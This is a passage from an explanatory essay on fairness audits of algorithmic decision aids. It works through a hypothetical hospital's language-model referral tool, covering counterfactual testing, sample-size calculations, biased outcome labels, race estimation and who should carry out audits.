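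The narrow definition probably did the most damage, because it let employers avoid the audit entirely. If the law had required employers to register every tool, including those they considered exempt, the city could have checked whether the exemptions were valid. The law also sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit does not measure whether the tool picks good workers, so even a tool that chose applicants at random would tend to get excellent ratios.

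Local Law 144 places its duties on employers and employment agencies, not on the companies that build the software. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, tests whether a vendor can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 the judge allowed him to sue Workday as the employers' agent, because he alleged that they had delegated applicant screening to its software. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The case concerns employment law, so it would not bind a court in a lending dispute. But Regulation B's definition of a creditor includes anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions. A vendor whose model in effect approves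 or refuses loans might fit that definition, while one whose software only copies figures from payslips probably would not.

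## What an audit of a deployed decision aid has to include

Suppose a hospital programme gives chronically ill patients a dedicated nurse but has only a few hundred places. The hospital's software retrieves each patient's recent notes and test results and puts them into a prompt for a language model, which estimates the patient's chance of an unplanned hospital stay in the next year. The software recommends every patient whose estimate is above a threshold and shows a short reason written by the model. A nurse makes the final decision. About 10% of the patients will have such a stay.

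An audit of this system needs eight steps, and the hospital can do most of them before it knows what happened to any patient:

| Step | What the hospital does | Needs known outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the decision and its harms | Chooses the groups, the measures and the largest gap it will accept | No |
| Test the whole configuration | Freezes the model version, prompt, retrieved data and threshold | No |
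| Run counterfactual pairs | Changes a sign of group membership and counts flips in each direction | No |
| Check errors against outcomes | Compares how many patients in need the system misses in each group | Yes |
| Examine the reasons | Compares the stated reasons across groups and tests whether they hold | No |
| Test how staff use the output | Compares nurses' decisions with and without the recommendation | Partly |
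| Repeat after each change | Reruns the tests when any part of the configuration changes | Partly |
| Publish and act | Reports the results and follows a rule set in advance | No |

### Fixing the decision and its harms

A hospital has to choose its fairness measures before it sees any audit results. These measures often conflict, so a hospital that chooses afterwards can usually find one that its system passes.

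An audit also needs a tolerance, the largest gap between groups that the auditor will accept. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, suggest that an auditor might base this on how unfair decisions were before the system was introduced. If nurses working alone miss patients who need help at a rate 3 percentage points higher for women than for men, the hospital might refuse any system with a larger gap. Singh, Xia and colleagues also advise auditors to define the population first. A test on patients from a wealthy suburb would be a poor guide to how the system performs in a city-centre clinic.

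An unneeded referral wastes a place, but a missed patient may end up in an emergency department, so the hospital's main measure should be the equal opportunity gap. Among patients heading for a hospital stay, this is the difference between groups in the share the system recommends for referral.

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, tried to weigh harms across whole fields. They scored eight models for fairness on 12 datasets and gave each dataset a weight $w_d$ of 3 for severe potential harm (such as medicine and law), 2 for moderate harm (such as education) or 1 for mild harm (such as news summaries). With $s_d$ as a model's score on dataset $d$, the overall result is

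$$\text{HALF} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_d w_d\, s_d}{\sum_d w_d}$$

The paper reports that the weights substantially change the ranking of models, but its own figures don't support this. It lists an "unweighted" score of 76.3 for Claude 4, while the plain average of that model's 12 scores is 60.9. The listed score matches Claude 4's result on a single chatbot test, and the same is true of the other seven models. With the correct averages, the weights only reorder models whose unweighted scores are within about a point of each other.

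The separate scores are more useful to a hospital than the total. GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 on film recommendations and 0.10 on one of the mental health datasets, and a psychiatric clinic couldn't see the low score from an average. The weights also have to fit the use. HALF treats summarisation as mild because its example is news, but a summary of a care record can affect how much help someone gets.

### Testing the configuration that patients will face

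A vendor's fairness results for the model alone don't cover the hospital's prompt, retrieved notes or threshold. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, for example, adding a real company's name, location and description of its culture raised Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates from about 2 percentage points to 11.

The details also interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. Adding Meta's description of itself produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in three leading commercial models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the gaps, but they came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers suspected that the phrases about diversity in Meta's text were responsible, but deleting them left the gaps about the same. These results concern hiring, so they don't predict what a hospital would find, but they show why a hospital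 whose prompt mentions its limited number of places should keep that sentence in the test.

The hospital also can't test the parts separately and combine the results. Suppose one model summarises the notes and a second scores the summaries. The second could give identical summaries the same score and still recommend fewer women, because the first leaves out more of their illnesses. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) make this point generally in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*: two components that each have a fairness guarantee can form a system without one.

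Some systems are agents, meaning the model takes actions, such as looking up another record, before it decides. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) set out to measure bias in such systems, using 7,909 decisions about hiring, lending and triage by three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B. In one condition, the model could ask for more information before deciding, and it did not ask significantly more often about any group. But it never received the information it asked for, and every condition was a single request to the model. The study therefore provides little evidence about agents that search a patient's file. An auditor of such an agent would need to record what it looked up for each group and what it found.

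### Running counterfactual pairs

To build the pairs, the hospital takes real patient files and changes every clear sign of the characteristic it is testing. This can take a lot of work. In the teaching applications, Gaebler and colleagues changed names and pronouns, removed mentions of a husband or wife, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three Texas universities chosen at random. They drew 20 names for each combination of race and gender from a public voter file, then asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender to check that the signals worked.

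Suppose that changing a patient from male to female turns "refer" into "don't refer" in 6% of pairs, and does the reverse in 4%. Pairs in which the answer stays the same reveal nothing about direction, so the test depends on the flips. Let $p_-$ be the share of pairs that flip against women and $p_+$ the share that flip in their favour. For a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, the usual approximation is

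$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(p_- + p_+)}{(p_- - p_+)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.10}{0.02^2} = 1{,}960 \text{ pairs}$$

The hospital should expect about 118 flips against women and 78 in their favour. A model that flips more often in both directions needs a larger test. If 16% of pairs flipped against women and 14% in their favour, the net harm would be the same, but the hospital would need about 5,880 pairs. The hospital should also measure the noise floor and plant a few gaps of known size to check that its analysis can find them.

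An audit that compares more than two groups can overstate bias, as Morla and colleagues did in an earlier draft. They gave each case six identities, combining three racial groups and two genders, and subtracted the lowest score from the highest. They then divided that spread by the difference between two runs of the same prompt, got a ratio of about 2.4 and interpreted it as bias. But six random numbers spread out more than two do. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected spread is $2.53\sigma$ for six draws and $1.13\sigma$ for two, so the ratio would be about 2.25 with no bias at all. The spread across six identities should be compared with the spread across six runs of the same prompt.

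After this correction, a test of whether the same groups consistently scored lower showed significant differences in four of 34 combinations of model, field and prompt. All four were in hiring, where white men scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The test showed no significant differences in lending or triage, but each had only 12 invented cases.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) defines unfairness as the largest gap between any two groups and keeps its sign, so the result shows which group is worse off. An auditor who uses this measure has to allow for chance, which alone will push the largest of many gaps above zero.

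A system can pass the pairs test and still treat groups differently through proxies. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the applications, the gaps in selection rates hardly changed, and the models could still infer race and gender accurately. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni group at a historically Black university over those from a mostly white university of similar standing. A hospital can use pairs to test some proxies, such as an address or a need for an interpreter, but it has to compare real outcomes to catch the rest.

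### Checking errors against outcomes

Suppose the system recommends 80% of the men who will have an unplanned stay and 75% of the women. Singh and colleagues give a formula for the number of cases needed to detect such a gap. With groups of equal size, the number of patients per group who actually have a stay must be

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16 + 0.1875)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

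Only one patient in ten has a stay, so the hospital needs about 10,900 labelled records for each group, or 21,800 in all. The number depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| Share caught, men and women | Stays needed per group | Records needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | about 80 | about 800 |
| 80% and 70% | about 290 | about 2,900 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 | about 10,900 |
| 80% and 78% | about 6,500 | about 65,000 |

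These figures are for detecting any gap at all. If the hospital tolerates a 2-point gap and wants to show that a 5-point gap exceeds that, it needs about 30,300 records per group. The groups can differ in size, but a very large majority group can't make up for a minority group that is too small. In the 5-point example, the group with the lower rate needs at least 5,900 records, however many the other has.

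The lack of labels therefore makes a language model attractive and prevents the hospital from checking it properly. In the insurance data described earlier, a conventional classifier overtook the language model on all three tasks with 256 labelled examples. A hospital with 21,800 labelled records could train a conventional classifier and would have less need for the language model. A hospital with only 200 labelled records could expect about 20 hospital stays among them, too few to detect even a 20-point gap reliably. The hospital might use the model for years without knowing whether the model misses more women than men.

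A hospital in that position can reduce the problem by first running the system silently, storing the recommendations without showing them to nurses, and waiting a year for the outcomes. This also avoids counting a patient as a false alarm when the new nurse has kept them out of hospital. Several hospitals could pool their results, provided they use the same configuration. A hospital can compare the share of each group that the system recommends without any outcomes, but a gap may reflect a real difference in illness.

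Statistical methods can also make better use of a small sample. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) shows that estimates of the gap between groups vary widely when an auditor has only 50 to 200 labelled cases, and proposes adding unlabelled cases to make the estimates more stable. Any such method must make assumptions about the unrecorded outcomes, so it can't fully substitute for recording them.

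*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for auditing a model with fewer requests. The method trains two small stand-in models to closely match every answer the audited model has given so far. One shows the largest gap between groups that those answers allow, and the other shows the smallest. The auditor then submits the cases on which the two disagree most, which narrows the range of possible gaps.

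This method took 144 requests on average to estimate a gap in AUC to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling. The test used a hate speech detector that the researchers had deliberately made very biased. For GPT-4.1 mini, tested on identifying people's professions from biographies, the figures were 340 and 1,748. The method assumes that the auditor already knows the correct answer and the group for every case, so it would help someone who pays for each request, but the hospital would still need all 21,800 labels.

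### When the outcome is biased

Even a complete set of outcomes can mislead. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial tool that was not a language model but had nearly the same purpose as the invented one. It scored patients for programmes that provide extra nurses and appointments. The industry estimates that tools of this kind cover about 200 million Americans a year.

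The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically selected anyone with a score in the top 3%. At the cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

The tool predicted how much a patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. The yearly averages show why that went wrong:

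| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Cost of care | 7,540 dollars | 8,442 dollars |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Black patients had 58% more illnesses, but their care cost only 12% more because unequal access meant less money went to treating them. An outcome audit that used cost as its label would have missed this, since the tool predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

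The invented hospital's label has a similar weakness. A patient who avoids hospital because of the bill has no unplanned stay on record, however ill she is. The hospital should repeat its comparison with a more direct measure of health, such as blood pressure, blood sugar or the number of active illnesses, and investigate if the results disagree. Choosing between labels may not require many records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method for this on the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found, and reports that 1,024 patients were enough to identify the less biased label.

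### When nobody recorded race

Obermeyer and colleagues could use the race that patients had reported to the hospital, but personal lenders generally have to estimate it. The platform that Coots and colleagues audited used a common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates race from a person's surname and address. In its basic form, the probability that someone with surname $s$ in area $g$ belongs to race $r$ is

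$$P(r \mid s, g) \propto P(r \mid s) \times P(g \mid r)$$

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in her area. For each group, the method multiplies the surname share by the chance of living in that area. The results are in the ratio 4 to 1, so it estimates an 80% chance that she is Black. The auditor counts her as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one.

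Errors in estimating applicants' race usually make gaps look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, but the estimated white group is 10% Black and the estimated Black group is 30% white. The approval rates will appear to be 58.5% and 49.5%, so a 15-point gap shrinks to 9. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to who gets approved. They may well be related, because the estimates rely on applicants' addresses and the audited model may use those too. A gap could then partly reflect how the lender treats a neighbourhood, regardless of the applicant's race.

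US regulators have used these estimates of race. They are good enough to show that a lender needs a closer look, but a small estimated gap between groups is weak evidence that the lender treats them equally. Counterfactual pairs avoid the need to estimate race, because the auditor chooses the race signal.

### Examining the reasons

Reading the model's reasons one by one is a poor way to find bias, because a biased model can still give neutral-sounding reasons. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 job applications for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning didn't mention the signal in any of them.

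The hospital can learn more by comparing reasons across many pairs, which is how researchers found that some models gave different reasons for denying the same mortgage application. It can also test whether a stated reason affected the score. If the model cites "poorly controlled diabetes" as its reason for recommending a patient, the hospital can edit the blood sugar readings to normal and run the prompt again. If the score stays the same, that suggests the stated reason had little effect on it.

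### Testing how staff use the output

The nurses' decisions can widen or close a gap in the recommendations. Suppose 100 women and 100 men are heading for a hospital stay, and the system recommends 75 of the women and 80 of the men. If nurses add 5 of the missed women and 8 of the missed men, the final totals are 80 and 88, and the gap grows from 5 percentage points to 8. If they add 10 women and 5 men, the gap disappears.

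In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out that staff differ in how sceptical they are and how free they are to disagree, and argue that an evaluation has to record both the output and how an organisation uses it.

The hospital could start with past cases, so that nobody gets worse care because of the test. It would give each nurse a set of files, show the recommendation for a random half of them, and compare the decisions by group. A few recommendations should be deliberately wrong, to measure how often nurses notice. Nurses who know they are in a test may read more carefully than on a busy ward, so a trial in normal use should follow.

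### Repeating the audit and acting on it

A new model version, a reworded prompt, another source of notes or a different threshold can each change the result, so each requires a new test. Repeating the pairs test takes only 3,920 requests, plus the repeated runs for the noise floor. The hospital can also reuse its labelled records. Because the labels record what happened to the patients, last year's records can test this year's version, as long as the hospital saved everything that went into the prompt.

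The published report should give the exact configuration tested, the number of people in each group, the gaps between groups with their margins of error, and the smallest gap the test could reliably have detected. Without that last figure, readers can't tell whether "no significant bias" means that any gap is small or that the test could have missed a large one.

The hospital should also decide in advance what it will do if the gap exceeds its tolerance. It might drop a field, reword the prompt, change the threshold, switch models or stop using the aid. Setting a lower threshold for women alone would be disparate treatment.

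Karvonen and Marks tested a repair inside the model. As a language model processes text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, $v$. The researchers averaged these lists for text about each of two groups and took the difference, which gives a direction $u$ that tracks, say, gender. They then moved every $v$ to the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along that direction:

$$v' = v - (\langle v, u \rangle - b)\,u$$

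This method cut the gaps in hiring decisions to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1, while scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also worked when an applicant's university was the only sign of their race. But it requires access to the model's internal workings, which a hospital renting a commercial model doesn't have. It could also do harm in medicine, where a patient's sex can change what a symptom means. A hospital that used it would have to check that the model still caught as many sick patients.

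### Who carries out the audit

| Auditor | What it can usually see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own staff | Patient records, outcomes, the prompt, the threshold and nurses' decisions | They work for the people who chose the system, and may not see inside the model |
| The vendor | The model's internal workings, and perhaps results from other customers | It has sales to protect, and doesn't know the local patients or how nurses use the system |
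| An independent auditor | The model's answers, plus whatever the hospital and vendor agree to share | It may never see the real prompt or the outcomes |

An independent auditor's access determines what they can find. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias as well as detect it because they had the tool's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health. They note that most researchers have to work "from the outside". Coots and colleagues never saw the platform's risk scores, so they could only infer the cause of the gaps from a substitute model.

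Raman and colleagues propose that companies supplying general-purpose models disclose whom they supply and study how their development choices affect fairness. Organisations that deploy the models would run the evaluations, because they are closer to the people affected. This is sensible, but it leaves the testing to organisations that want to keep using the system.

Internal and external auditors may also set out to prove opposite things. Singh and colleagues describe an external test that assumes the gap is within tolerance until the data show otherwise, so almost any system passes if there are too few cases. They suggest that an internal auditor who wants to show that a system is fair should reverse the assumption, so that the system fails if there are too few cases. A hospital that plans to advertise a good result should have to meet this second standard, whoever runs the test.

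In the best arrangement for the invented hospital, an outside auditor would choose the cases, run the analysis and have the right to publish the results. The vendor would keep the tested version available, and the hospital would provide records and outcomes on its own computers to protect patients' privacy.

The auditor's cases should stay secret so that nobody can tune the system to them. AgentFairBench, for example, withholds some of its cases but publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, which would no longer match if anyone altered a case. Its leaderboard also marks whether the developers reran a model on the secret cases, only checked its saved answers, or accepted the submitter's results unverified.

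### Objections to auditing

Anthis and colleagues argue that no general-purpose language model can be fair in the strict sense that researchers apply to narrow systems. Nobody can make such a model unaware of race and gender, because its training text is full of information about them. A fairness result for one population may not hold for another. Information that would be improper in a loan decision, such as pregnancy, may be essential in a medical one, so removing it everywhere would damage the model. They say they did not develop the argument mathematically and that new frameworks might overcome it.

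Their argument is convincing against a vendor that advertises a "fair" model. It is much weaker against an audit of one configuration, used for one decision about one hospital's patients, and they recommend testing in specific contexts. The audit's result would not apply to another hospital, or even to the same hospital's emergency department.

Another objection is that audits become paperwork. New York's Local Law 144, for example, led to only 19 published audits in its first six months, according to a count that Gaebler and colleagues cite. Raman and colleagues accept that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability, but they cite audits of predictive policing that led to public outcry and to the systems being suspended or modified.

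They also prefer duties to collect and share information over fixed limits on results, such as the four-fifths rule, because fairness depends on the context. That is a good reason not to impose one limit on every use, but the hospital should still set its own, because without one its managers could explain away any result.

An audit should measure the existing process in the same way as the model, because human decisions are sometimes worse, as the federal judges who favoured a sympathetic defendant showed. A hospital that rejected a system with a 3-point gap in favour of nurses with a 6-point gap would be harming patients. Since nurses will still make the decision, the audit should compare nurses alone with nurses using the model. A model also applies the same mistake to every patient, so its bias can affect more people than one nurse's.

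An organisation should reject some uses before auditing them. A small gap on a counterfactual test can't justify a decision that has no sound basis, since a system that chose patients by lottery would show no gap at all. Researchers have asked models to convict or acquit someone based on a single tweet, and closing the gap between dialects would not have made those verdicts acceptable. An organisation should also refuse a use if a mistake would be severe and hard to reverse and it has no reliable way to find out how often the system is wrong. The invented hospital is in a better position, because a nurse can still refer a patient the model missed, and within a year the hospital will know who needed help.
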